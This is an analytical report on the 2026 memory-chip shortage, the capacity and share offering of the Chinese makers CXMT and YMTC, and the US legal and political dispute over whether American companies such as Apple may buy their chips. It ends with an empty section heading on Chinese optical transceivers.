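Memory prices were already rising fast in autumn 2025. CXMT's average selling price rose 68 percent in the fourth quarter, according to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. By February 2026, DRAM and flash cost more than seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint.

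The table shows how DRAM contract prices have changed since then. The first figure is from the bank UBS, reported in The Standard's *China's CXMT wins 20 billion yuan memory supply deal with Tencent*. The next two are TrendForce's, from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The last is TrendForce's forecast of 1 December, from 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Change from the previous quarter |
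|---|---|
| First | about +95% |
| Second | about +80% |
| Third | about +40% |
| Fourth (forecast, ordinary DRAM) | +10% to +15% |

Together, the first three increases would make DRAM almost five times as expensive as at the end of 2025 (1.95 × 1.8 × 1.4 = 4.9), but most buyers paid less than that. If revenue rose to 4.7 times what it was a year earlier and shipments grew somewhat, the average price per gigabyte rose to roughly 4 to 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Long-term contracts are one reason for the difference, since about half of purchases now have a price ceiling.

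The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, or $15.20 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in a 16-gigabyte laptop costs $243. 404K Research's *CXMT Deep Dive* reports that the bank Nomura uses a 2025 average of $4 per gigabyte, at which the same memory would have cost $64.

### Who goes short

The big cloud companies can get memory, but it is eating their budgets. TrendForce expects their capital spending to rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, and memory's share of it to go from 47 to 68 percent. If total spending in 2025 was 100, the forecast works out as follows:

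| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

So the companies would spend 50 percent more in 2027 but have about 9 percent less for processors, buildings, networks and power. This is only a forecast, made in August when prices were rising faster than they are now. But it suggests that expensive memory could hold back AI construction even at companies that never run short of chips.

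Smaller cloud companies and universities have less money and weaker claims on supply. Server manufacturers are still short of ordinary memory modules, and a lack of packaging capacity and small components makes it harder to produce the mix customers want.

DRAM can account for up to 30 percent of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent going into 2026, and Apple blamed memory when it raised prices in June. Smartphone makers have been cutting production. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, has reported higher costs for its base stations. Carmakers need a long time to approve a new component, so they can't quickly switch to whichever supplier has chips.

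The shortage has helped some small memory makers. Nanya of Taiwan, which makes older types of DRAM that the leading makers are abandoning, increased its revenue by 60 percent in one quarter. According to ChinaTalk, China's SMIC has said that its orders are suffering because customers who can't find memory see no point in ordering the processor that goes with it.

### When might it end?

Forecasters mostly expect prices to stop rising well before they fall. At an event in Seoul in November, TrendForce predicted that DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would make DRAM 8 to 31 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects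 prices to level off around the middle of the year.

Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Wang and colleagues estimate that DRAM supply falls short of demand by a high-single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low-to-mid-teens percentage in 2027, and they think the shortage could last through 2028. In *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO*, Morningstar expects new capacity to ease the shortage from late 2027 and push prices down from 2029. Intel's chief executive has said the shortage won't ease until 2028. SK hynix's chief executive has warned that demand will outpace supply by 2030 even with new plants, but customers who believe that are more likely to sign long contracts with SK hynix.

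Most of the disagreement is about AI demand. The plants under construction are fairly easy to count, but nobody can be sure what cloud companies will want to buy in 2028. If those companies cut spending, the shortage could end before many of the plants open.

Memory may become harder to get over the next few months, even though price increases are slowing. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments will grow, but the figure may refer to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

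### How much CXMT and YMTC can make

In seven years, CXMT has grown from a tiny producer to almost the size of Micron, measured by how many wafers it can process. In the table, the 2019 figure is from Tech Buzz China, the 2020 figure is a Citrini Research estimate reported by TweakTown, and the early 2024 figure is from Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). The rest are estimates and forecasts by Wang and colleagues.

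| Date | CXMT's capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 20,000 |
| 2020 | 40,000 |
| Start of 2024 | 100,000 |
| End of 2025 | 265,000 |
| End of 2026 | 350,000 |
| End of 2027 | 420,000 |
| End of 2028 | 500,000 |

They expect Samsung to have 720,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, SK hynix 595,000 and Micron 385,000. CXMT would then have 17 percent of the four companies' wafers. Its share of the memory is much smaller because its older process fits less memory onto each wafer. Morningstar puts CXMT's share of the world's DRAM, measured in bits, at 1 percent in 2021 and 9 percent in 2025, and expects 10 percent in 2026.

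Forecasts of CXMT's share of the world's DRAM bits in 2028 vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects 11 percent, while Nomura expects about 18 percent, assuming that CXMT's bit output grows by 40 to 45 percent a year. To grow that fast, CXMT would need plenty of new equipment and a smooth move to a denser process, and US export controls make both harder.

CXMT started with DDR4 and low-power chips for phones, and now makes the current generation of both types. Servers brought in 26.5 percent of its revenue in 2025, up from 8.4 percent in 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the share of its chips that work is below the 85 to 90 percent normal for a mature process of this type. CXMT has engineering samples of DRAM made on the process after its next one, according to *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the third-quarter report of its listed parent, 长鑫科技.

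Chinese memory isn't especially cheap currently. In early 2026 CXMT's average price was only 5 to 10 percent below those of the three leaders, and Reuters reported in July that CXMT's server modules had recently cost more than Samsung's. CXMT also has higher production costs. According to Wang and colleagues, the difference is more than 30 percent per bit of DDR5. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026) put it at 20 to 30 percent.

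High prices make those costs almost irrelevant. CXMT's gross margin was 89.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent 10.5 yuan to produce memory that it sold for 100 yuan. In 2023 it spent 213 yuan for the same amount of sales. If CXMT now gets $14 for a gigabyte, its cost is about $1.50, and a competitor with 30 percent lower costs per bit would spend about $1.05. Both would make large profits at $14, but if the price fell to $1.30, only the competitor would make money.

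YMTC is harder to assess because it publishes less. The blog Borecraft puts YMTC's two Wuhan plants at about 200,000 wafers a month and reports plans for three more, each with a capacity of 100,000. The first was due to begin increasing production in the second half of 2026, and YMTC reportedly wants to use about half of it for DRAM. The other half, for flash, would raise YMTC's output by a quarter. YMTC had about 11 percent of the flash market earlier in 2026, according to a Counterpoint figure in The Wire China, and 16 percent of shipments in the third quarter. The new flash output would therefore add roughly 3 to 4 percent to world supply once the plant is full. The DRAM output is more speculative, since YMTC has so far only sent samples to customers.

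### CXMT's share offering

CXMT sold shares to the public in July 2026 at 8.66 yuan each. It had planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan from the sale, but the offering was set to raise 57.9 billion yuan ($8.5 billion), according to the offering notice in 中国证券报 (2026). On 27 July, their first day of trading in Shanghai, the shares opened 472 percent higher and briefly made CXMT the most valuable company listed in mainland China.

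The prospectus assigned 20.5 billion yuan to production lines and better DRAM processes, and 9 billion yuan to research. It included no separate HBM project, but Counterpoint expects some of the money to go to HBM. The plans for the rest are vague.

The offering is large, but it matters less for CXMT's expansion than the cash the company generates itself. Its operations brought in 255 billion yuan in cash in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times what the offering was due to raise. As long as memory prices stay high, CXMT can now pay for plants out of its own profits. The more immediate limits on its expansion are getting the machines and finishing the buildings.

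CXMT also has to decide how much ordinary DRAM to give up for HBM. ChinaTalk expected it to use 20 percent of its wafers for HBM this year. Wang and colleagues expect about 30,000 wafers a month, or 9 percent, by the end of 2026. They note that DDR and low-power DRAM made up about 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025. They expect government pressure to raise HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month by 2028. Of the 150,000 wafers a month that CXMT would add over those two years, only 80,000 would be for ordinary DRAM.

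### How much is already sold?

Nearly all of CXMT's customers are Chinese, and only 3 percent of its 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Tencent, the internet company, has agreed to buy more than 20 billion yuan ($2.94 billion) of server memory over three to five years, according to Reuters sources cited in TechNode's *CXMT and Tencent reportedly reach $2.94 billion DRAM supply agreement* (2026). In July, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a five-year deal worth more than $7 billion.

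These contracts tie up only a small share of CXMT's output. Together they are worth $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, or about 4 percent of CXMT's 2026 revenue, which will be about $57 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. CXMT may commit much more, however. Its management said in October that it was negotiating long-term agreements with several leading customers, according to 金融界's *长鑫科技三季度营收环比增约19.3%，公司管理层称已完成对长鑫集电增资* (2026). Customers' advance payments had reached 7 billion yuan by the end of September, up from less than half a billion at the start of the year.

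DigiTimes reported that CXMT's output was booked until the end of 2027, with Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple first in line. If so, some American companies have already secured access to CXMT's chips. But we can't tell from their place in line how many chips they will get, and Beijing could still press CXMT to serve Chinese customers first. Alibaba, a major customer, also owns nearly 4 percent of CXMT.

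### What free access would add

ChinaTalk starts with what it calls a naive calculation. After subtracting wafers used for HBM, it estimates that the three leaders have 957,000 wafers a month for ordinary DRAM and CXMT has 240,000. By this calculation, opening the American market to CXMT would increase supply by 25 percent (240 ÷ 957). If a CXMT wafer holds two-thirds as much memory as a competitor's, the increase would be about 17 percent.

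Either number is a reasonable estimate of how much more memory American companies could bid for. Neither is an increase in world supply, because someone already buys those chips. To see the difference, suppose the world makes 100 units of DRAM and CXMT makes 10 of them:

| What happens when American companies can buy freely | Change in world supply | Change for buyers outside China |
|---|---|---|
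| They take 2 units from Chinese buyers, who replace them with Korean memory | 0 | 0 |
| They take 2 units from Chinese buyers, who do without | 0 | +2 |
| CXMT makes 10 percent more than it had planned | +1 | up to +1 |

The first case is probably closest to the truth in the short run. Tencent and Xiaomi need memory as much as Dell, and they can legally buy ordinary DRAM from Samsung. The third case would take time because CXMT is already expanding as fast as construction allows, and Wang and colleagues doubt it could go much faster.

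The effect on prices depends on how easily buyers can cut back. If a 10 percent price rise makes them buy 2 to 5 percent less, which is plausible for a part every computer needs, then 1 percent more supply would lower prices by roughly 2 to 5 percent, and 2 percent more would lower them by roughly 4 to 10 percent. Without extra supply, there is little reason for the world price to fall.

ChinaTalk is somewhat more optimistic. It estimates that access to CXMT could reduce coming price increases by 5 to 15 percent, so a 20 percent increase would become 17 to 19 percent, but it gives no detailed calculation. It doesn't expect American companies to get many chips, so the benefit would come mainly from bargaining. The leading manufacturers have been using contracts that let them raise the price after delivery, and a customer that had approved CXMT's memory could threaten to leave unless it got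 a fixed price.

That threat is weak while CXMT has no chips to spare and charges about the same as Samsung. It would be much stronger in a slump, when CXMT would be looking for customers. Korean analysts worry about this too, and one told The Investor that approval by PC and phone makers could make CXMT a considerable burden on Korean companies in the next downturn.

A narrower proposal would let American companies use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. Apple, which has lobbied for access, has considered this for the iPhone. Supporters argue that every CXMT chip in an iPhone sold in China frees a Samsung or SK hynix chip for a phone sold elsewhere. That is true for Apple, but it is true for the market as a whole only if CXMT makes an additional chip or a Chinese company gives one up and doesn't replace it. Otherwise, Apple gets a chip that a company such as Xiaomi would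 have used, and that company tries to buy the chip Apple no longer needs.

By the same reasoning, American buyers already benefit from CXMT's growth. When CXMT opens a production line, its Chinese customers need less Korean memory, and Samsung has more to sell to everyone else. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 105,000 for the three leaders together. CXMT's addition is about a quarter of its capacity, so it should equal a little over 2 percent of the world's DRAM. CXMT's prices support the idea of a single world market, because they would probably be well below Samsung's if trade barriers had trapped its memory inside China.

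While the shortage lasts, limits on the machines CXMT can buy may hurt American memory customers more than limits on buying its chips, because the machine limits reduce how many chips are made, while the purchase limits mostly change who gets them. But Chinese expansion could not end the shortage soon even without the controls. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to supply 12 percent of the world's DRAM in 2027 and predict a shortfall of about the same size that year, so closing the gap would require additional output roughly equal to all of CXMT's.

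## 2026: the dispute over buying Chinese memory

Private American companies may legally buy memory from CXMT and YMTC. In 2026 Apple wanted to buy from CXMT, and Micron and lawmakers from both parties tried to stop it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed the idea, but as of early December the government does not appear to have issued a rule forbidding it.

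### The 1260H list and Section 805

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. A company can be on the list without selling anything to the armed forces. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a sentence or two of reasons for each company on the current list. The Pentagon listed CXMT for its affiliation with the ministry that regulates China's electronics industry and with SASAC, the agency that manages state-owned companies. It listed YMTC for indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with the same ministry and with the agency that oversees the defence industry.

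For many other companies, including Alibaba, the Pentagon also cited their contribution to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. It did not give that reason for CXMT or YMTC.

The main legal consequence of being listed is that Section 805 of the 2024 defence act restricts Pentagon purchases in two stages (DLA Piper, 2026). Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with a listed company. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy a listed company's goods through anyone else. The first stage probably changes little for memory, because the Pentagon has no obvious reason to order chips directly from CXMT. The second has an exception for components, so it appears not to cover a CXMT chip inside another company's laptop. Section 5949 will cover that laptop from December 2027.

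The list now also affects research funding. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Pentagon guidance from March bars universities from spending Pentagon money on fundamental research that uses a listed company's equipment.

### The February list

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon sent the Federal Register a new list that left out CXMT and YMTC. The Federal Register displays documents to the public before publishing them, and the Pentagon asked to withdraw the list while it was still on display. The Pentagon gave no reason in its letter, according to Martina and Alper of Reuters.

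Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the notice was withdrawn after about half an hour, reappeared the next morning and was withdrawn again that evening. The official record for 13 February, the Federal Register's *02/13/2026 Public Inspection Issue* (2026), mentions only one withdrawal request and says that the document would stay on display until 17 February, which may be why it reappeared.

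The Federal Register never published the Pentagon's February list, which left out CXMT and YMTC, so the two memory makers were never removed. The Pentagon filed its next list on 8 June, and the Federal Register published it two days later. That notice treats the January 2025 list as the previous one and removes ten companies from it, but CXMT and YMTC are not among them. DLA Piper found the June list almost identical to February's, except that it included CXMT and YMTC.

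Officials seem to have changed their minds about two companies and almost nothing else, and they have not publicly explained why. The original plan was also odd, because on the day the Pentagon tried to drop CXMT and YMTC, it and other agencies filed the proposed rule to stop federal agencies from buying both companies' chips.

### The lawsuits

YMTC had already sued the Pentagon in December 2025. It complained that the department had listed it twice without notice or a chance to respond, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Sues Pentagon Over Military Designation* (2025).

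CXMT sued the Pentagon in the federal district court in Washington after the June list came out. It argues that the decision was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process, according to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*. CXMT says it spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information, and that the department never properly explained why it announced the company's removal in February and then relisted it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

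A ruling in another case may help CXMT. On 7 August, Judge James Boasberg of the same court stopped the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-research company, while WuXi's lawsuit continues. The Pentagon had justified that listing in a single sentence, much like the one it used for CXMT. The Pentagon claimed that a state-owned company held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but it had misread its source. The figure was the share of one investment fund's money that was in WuXi stock, and the fund owned only about 0.001 percent of WuXi. Boasberg also found the Pentagon's other two reasons deficient, according to Ropes & Gray.

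But Boasberg objected to bad evidence, not short explanations, and left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again on accurate grounds. In 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the listings of two other Chinese companies, the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai. CXMT also has much more substantial links to the state than WuXi does. State-owned shareholders held more than 35 percent of CXMT before its share offering, according to the *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026) from Senator Schumer's office.

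If CXMT wins, Section 805 will no longer apply to it, and it will lose a damaging label. Section 5949 will still apply because Congress named CXMT in the law itself.

### Why a private company can buy the chips

Neither the Pentagon's list nor the Entity List forbids commercial purchases. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, explains that an American company would need an export licence to give either manufacturer the technical information required for a customised part. It can buy standard chips and negotiate the price without a licence.

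Memory is mostly a standard product. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, told the Wall Street Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory Apple uses. But before a phone maker approves a new supplier, engineers from both companies may work together to find out why some chips overheat or fail. Sharing some of that technical information might require a licence even if buying the chips does not.

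| Transaction | Allowed? | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple buys standard CXMT memory for iPhones sold in China | Yes | None |
| Apple gives YMTC technical details for a customised chip | Only with a licence | Export controls |
| A PC maker sells American households laptops with CXMT memory | Yes | None, though it may owe tariffs |
| The Pentagon buys memory modules from CXMT | No, since June 2026 | Section 805 |
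| A federal agency buys a laptop with CXMT memory in 2028 | No, without a waiver or exception | Section 5949 |

### Apple's request and the response

American companies were looking at CXMT by the spring. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis said there was "definitely increasing interest" in its memory, but that politics would make buyers hesitate (The Wire China, *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?*, 2026). Dell and HP were evaluating the chips by August, according to Akhter's *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

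Apple approached the Commerce Department in May or earlier, seeking a guarantee that the department would not add CXMT to the Entity List, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*. A listing could have cut CXMT off from machines and spare parts after Apple had spent months approving its chips, though it would not have made Apple's purchases illegal. Apple had already dropped YMTC in 2022 as similar pressure grew.

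Akhter reports that officials took CXMT off a draft of the Entity List in 2024, and that an interagency review has since approved adding the company, though it still isn't on the published list.

In July the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT memory for devices sold in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, then wrote to Lutnick. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they asked the administration to:

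- tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List
- forbid American companies, by executive order or agency directive, to buy memory from CXMT, YMTC or any company on the Entity List or the 1260H list for use in AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure
- work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both companies out of allied supply chains

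The ban proposed in the second request would stop a cloud company from putting CXMT memory in a server. It might not cover Apple's plan, which the lawmakers objected to by name, because an iPhone or a household laptop doesn't clearly belong in any of the four categories.

Micron was lobbying the White House against Apple's plan at the same time. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) describes a choice for President Trump between cheaper products and domestic chip production. On 29 July seven senators, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Republicans Mike Crapo and Jim Banks, asked Apple to commit to using no CXMT or YMTC memory anywhere in the world, and to answer by 21 August. Apple does not appear to have made that commitment publicly.

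By August Apple was testing CXMT's chips in MacBooks as well as iPhones, according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026). On 14 August the Wall Street Journal published Lutnick's reply: "The Trump administration is not in favor of that." He said he had told Apple so "plainly".

Lutnick's statement didn't quite settle the matter. Later that month, Yang (2026) reported in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* that Trump was still considering approval. TechSpot linked the decision to talks with Beijing before a planned visit by Xi Jinping. Trump and Xi met in November, but neither government seems to have announced a decision on memory. Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on CXMT that month, which suggests that he, at least, did not think the existing rules were enough.

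Congress has concentrated on exports. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that three chip bills were expected to be in the Senate's defence bill. All three are now in the final text, and they restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. None of the provisions reported so far would stop a private company from buying Chinese memory.

### Money for the Chinese armed forces

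Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that every American purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory. There is little public evidence for this. The Pentagon's published reasons concern CXMT's links to civilian agencies, and CXMT says it sells its chips for civilian and commercial use. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it keeps secret, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list. There is also a publicly known indirect link, since CXMT supplies Huawei, whose AI processors the armed forces could use.

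Apple's purchases would add little to CXMT's revenue, because CXMT already sells everything it makes and Apple would mostly replace other customers. TechSpot estimates that Apple needs about 600 million gigabytes for the Chinese market, or 12 gigabytes for each of 50 million devices. At $14 a gigabyte, that memory would cost $8.4 billion, about 15 percent of CXMT's likely revenue for 2026. If Apple paid 5 percent more than the customers it replaced, CXMT would gain about $400 million, less than 1 percent of its revenue.

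In a slump, by contrast, CXMT would have chips it couldn't otherwise sell, so almost all of Apple's money would be additional revenue.

Apple's engineers might help CXMT more than Apple's money would. ChinaTalk notes that they would help CXMT make phone memory that runs cooler and more consistently than the industry standard requires, and some of those improvements could carry over to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Apple's approval would also impress other customers. Akhter quotes a note from the bank Citi that calls even Apple's interest "a strong validation" of CXMT's reliability. But ChinaTalk argues that China's phone makers and cloud companies already push CXMT beyond the standard, so Apple would speed up CXMT's progress only a little.

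ChinaTalk also suggests that American orders could slow China's AI industry by tempting CXMT to make less HBM. It estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM only when the yield of the stacking process reaches about 60 percent, and CXMT is far below that. If foreign customers wanted more ordinary DRAM, CXMT might use 15 percent of its wafers for HBM instead of 20. This is possible but seems unlikely, because ordinary DRAM is already extremely profitable for CXMT and Beijing wants the HBM anyway.

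### What a memory chip could do to its owner

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that memory chips are "not passive devices" because they receive updates to their firmware, the software built into hardware. An adversary could tamper with the firmware to steal data. Whether he is right depends on the kind of memory.

A DRAM chip is almost passive. It stores or returns data when the processor sends it a command and an address. It has no network connection and can't start a transfer, so a malicious chip could not send a user's files to Beijing on its own. Ordinary DRAM chips also don't take firmware updates while in use.

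A memory chip could still do some harm, because the processor relies on the data it reads from memory. In 2015 Google researchers showed that a program could read the same rows of ordinary DRAM so often that bits flipped in neighbouring rows, and could use those errors to take control of the computer. That weakness was accidental, but a manufacturer could build in a deliberate one, or design a chip to fail when it received a particular pattern of data. An attacker would still need to get the program or the pattern onto the machine, and somebody who can do that often has easier ways to break in.

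Sobolik's description fits solid-state drives much better. A drive has a controller chip running firmware that controls what the drive returns when the computer requests a file. Also in 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that hackers had rewritten the firmware of hard drives from several manufacturers to hide their software there. A YMTC drive with a YMTC controller would therefore deserve more suspicion than a YMTC flash chip paired with a controller the buyer trusts. Apple, for example, encrypts data before it reaches the flash chip, so the chip never holds a readable copy.

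A ban on one brand of DRAM would also not cover other Chinese parts on the same module. Server memory modules carry small chips that pass commands to the DRAM. Montage, a Chinese company, is one of the main suppliers of these chips, and its customers include Korean and American memory makers.

No memory maker is publicly known to have sabotaged its own chips. The risk of sabotage is a good reason to keep Chinese memory out of weapons and intelligence systems, where even a remote chance of failure matters, but a weak reason to stop Apple from using it in phones for Chinese customers.

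### Dependence

Akhter, a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, thinks the question of tampering is too narrow, because China could gain power over American companies even through chips that work perfectly. Apple, for example, did not plan to depend on Chinese factories, but by 2015 it was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain. It later moved Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator, limited a file-sharing feature that protesters had used, and removed foreign messaging apps from its Chinese app store on the day regulators ordered it to.

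Memory is easier to replace than a network of factories. DRAM follows common industry standards, so a buyer can approve chips from several companies and change how much it buys from each. ChinaTalk puts CXMT at least three process generations behind the leaders, and CXMT can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will keep making ordinary DRAM, partly because they use it to perfect each new process before making HBM with that process.

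A Chinese export ban on DRAM would also be weaker than one on rare earths. China supplies only about a tenth of the world's DRAM, and any chips it kept at home would free Korean memory for other buyers. Buyers would face delays and higher prices while they changed suppliers, particularly during a shortage, but most of the memory would still be available.

The danger is greater for older types of memory, which the leading companies are giving up. *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, warns that Europe could come to depend on Chinese memory for cars, industrial automation and medical equipment. Buyers in these industries care a lot about price and often don't need the newest chips. Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond also make older memory, but they are much smaller than CXMT. If Washington wants to prevent dependence, it should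 probably worry more about the cheap memory in factory controllers than about the memory in iPhones.

### Could cheap Chinese memory ruin Micron?

Ten companies held about 80 percent of the DRAM market in 1995, and most of them have since left it. Slumps pushed prices below cost, and companies without enough money went bankrupt or sold their businesses. Government help did not always save them. Japan put 30 billion yen of public money into Elpida, which collapsed less than three years later.

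Akhter expects CXMT to survive the next slump because Beijing will pay for its losses, while Micron has to answer to ordinary investors. CXMT's record partly supports this. The city of Hefei financed the company when private investors would not, and CXMT lost $1.2 billion in 2024, when memory prices were rising.

CXMT's prices are currently close to its competitors', so American buyers are not rewarding it for undercutting anyone. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about the next slump.

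CXMT may not need the state's help the next time prices fall either. If memory fell to $1.20 a gigabyte and CXMT made 6 billion gigabytes a year at a cost of $1.50 each, it would lose $1.8 billion a year. Its operations brought in about $37 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and saving a tenth of that would cover two years of those losses. Micron has also profited from the boom and has lower costs, so it is in better shape than Elpida was.

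An American purchase ban would do little to protect Micron if CXMT cut prices in China. Samsung and SK hynix would lose sales there and offer their memory to Micron's customers elsewhere. The ban would keep CXMT's chips out of American products, but it wouldn't stop world prices from falling. Subsidies or long purchase contracts would help Micron more directly. Akhter recommends such contracts, along with faster permits for new plants.

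Micron also benefits from scarcity, which is a reason to treat its advice with caution. According to CSIS, the three leading memory makers, including Micron, have warned that government intervention could harm the market over time, yet Micron was asking the government to block a customer's deal with a competitor.

### Relief for buyers

Sabih Khan of Apple said the shortage meant "we have to look at all options", including pushing existing suppliers to make more in the United States.

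CXMT can't offer Apple much yet because it has few chips to spare. The 600 million gigabytes that Apple needs for China would be about a tenth of CXMT's annual output, so Apple would probably have to start with far less and benefit mainly by gaining bargaining power.

Opponents argue against the purchases by pointing to CXMT's lack of spare chips, but this shortage also weakens their other arguments. If Apple can buy very little from CXMT, its orders won't make the United States dependent or pay for many new factories. Both the benefits and the dangers depend mostly on what happens after the shortage, when CXMT has memory to spare and Apple has already approved it. Williams describes the same choice for American buyers of ordinary DRAM, who must weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations (*Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, CSIS, November 2026).

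### Using Chinese memory only in China

Apple proposed putting CXMT memory only in devices it sells in China. This would remove almost all of the tampering risk for Americans, and other companies would supply the memory for Apple's American products. Apple's Chinese competitors already use CXMT's chips, so a ban would put Apple at a disadvantage against companies such as Xiaomi without keeping any CXMT chips out of China.

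The seven senators rejected the idea because, after Apple has approved a chip, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". They also argued that CXMT would get the revenue and prestige wherever Apple sold the phones. They are right about the prestige. Their point about worldwide use is weaker, because the government could still step in if Apple tried to use the chips in American products. To do so, it would need a rule ready and a president willing to enforce it while prices were high.

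ChinaTalk first recommends allowing Chinese memory only in products sold in China, but its conclusion ranks that option below wider access with tariffs or limits on how much a company may buy. It also suggests letting companies buy now and closing the market later, which would leave CXMT with more factory capacity than it could use. That would be difficult to arrange because CXMT can see the risk, and American companies that had come to rely on its chips would lobby to keep the market open.

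The China-only plan seems better than a complete ban if the main concern is the security of American users. It does less to address worries about helping CXMT improve. Limiting the technical help Apple can give would be a sensible addition, though existing export controls may partly do this already. The larger problem is that Apple doesn't need a licence for an ordinary purchase, so officials can't use one to impose conditions, and Apple's promise to use the chips only in China would be voluntary.

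### What could impose a real ban

The Commerce Department's strongest tool is its authority over information and communications technology supply chains, which comes from the 2019 executive order. The department can forbid the purchase, import or use of technology from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China, if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States. The definition of technology covers products for storing and processing data, so it clearly includes memory.

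The department can use this power in two ways. It can investigate particular transactions, tell the companies its initial decision, give them 30 days to respond, and then ban the transactions or allow them under conditions. It did this in 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It can also write a rule for a whole class of products, as it did for cars in January 2025. The car rule gave manufacturers until the 2027 model year to remove Chinese software and until 2030 to remove Chinese hardware, which suggests how long a ban on chips inside products might take.

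The first method could solve the problem with Apple's promise. The department could open a case on CXMT and let Apple buy the chips on condition that it uses them only in devices sold in China. Banning those purchases would be harder to justify, because the executive order is mainly about risks to American networks, infrastructure and users, and phones sold in China pose little risk to any of them. The department would have to rely on the order's general wording about national security and argue that strengthening CXMT is itself a risk.

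The president could also issue a new order under the same emergency law. The Supreme Court ruled in February that this law doesn't authorise tariffs, but the law expressly allows a president to prohibit imports and other transactions involving foreign property. The president could also use Section 232, since the semiconductor investigation is complete and that section allows limits on imports as well as tariffs.

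| Measure | CXMT memory in an American data centre | In an iPhone sold in the United States | In an iPhone sold in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department supply-chain rule | Banned, if the rule covers servers | Banned, if the rule covers phones | Possible, but legally weaker |
| New emergency order by the president | Banned, if the order says so | Banned, if the order says so | Banned, if it covers American companies' purchases abroad |
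| Section 232 import limits | New imports only | Banned, if the limits cover finished phones | Not affected |
| Directive that Moolenaar and Whitesides proposed | Banned | Probably not affected | Probably not affected |
| Entity List entry for CXMT | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |

A patent case could block some imports without the president having to start it. The International Trade Commission can exclude products that infringe American patents. The senators asked Apple whether CXMT and YMTC have licences for the patents they need. Micron would have to prove infringement, and an order would normally cover only the companies Micron named in its complaint.

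To comply with a ban on chips inside finished products, companies would have to know who made the memory they use. In 2024, many could not say who made their mature-node chips, but memory should be easier to trace because it is expensive and comes from few manufacturers. A ban would cost American companies less now than later, because CXMT still sells almost all its memory in China and few American companies would have to replace it yet.

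## 2026: Chinese optical transceivers and the FCC

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, the modules that connect the machines in an AI data centre. Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's supply, and American cloud companies warned that a ban could delay their construction plans. As of early December, the FCC did not appear to have adopted the ban, and officials were considering a version that would have little effect before 2028.

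### What a transceiver does and how many a cluster needs

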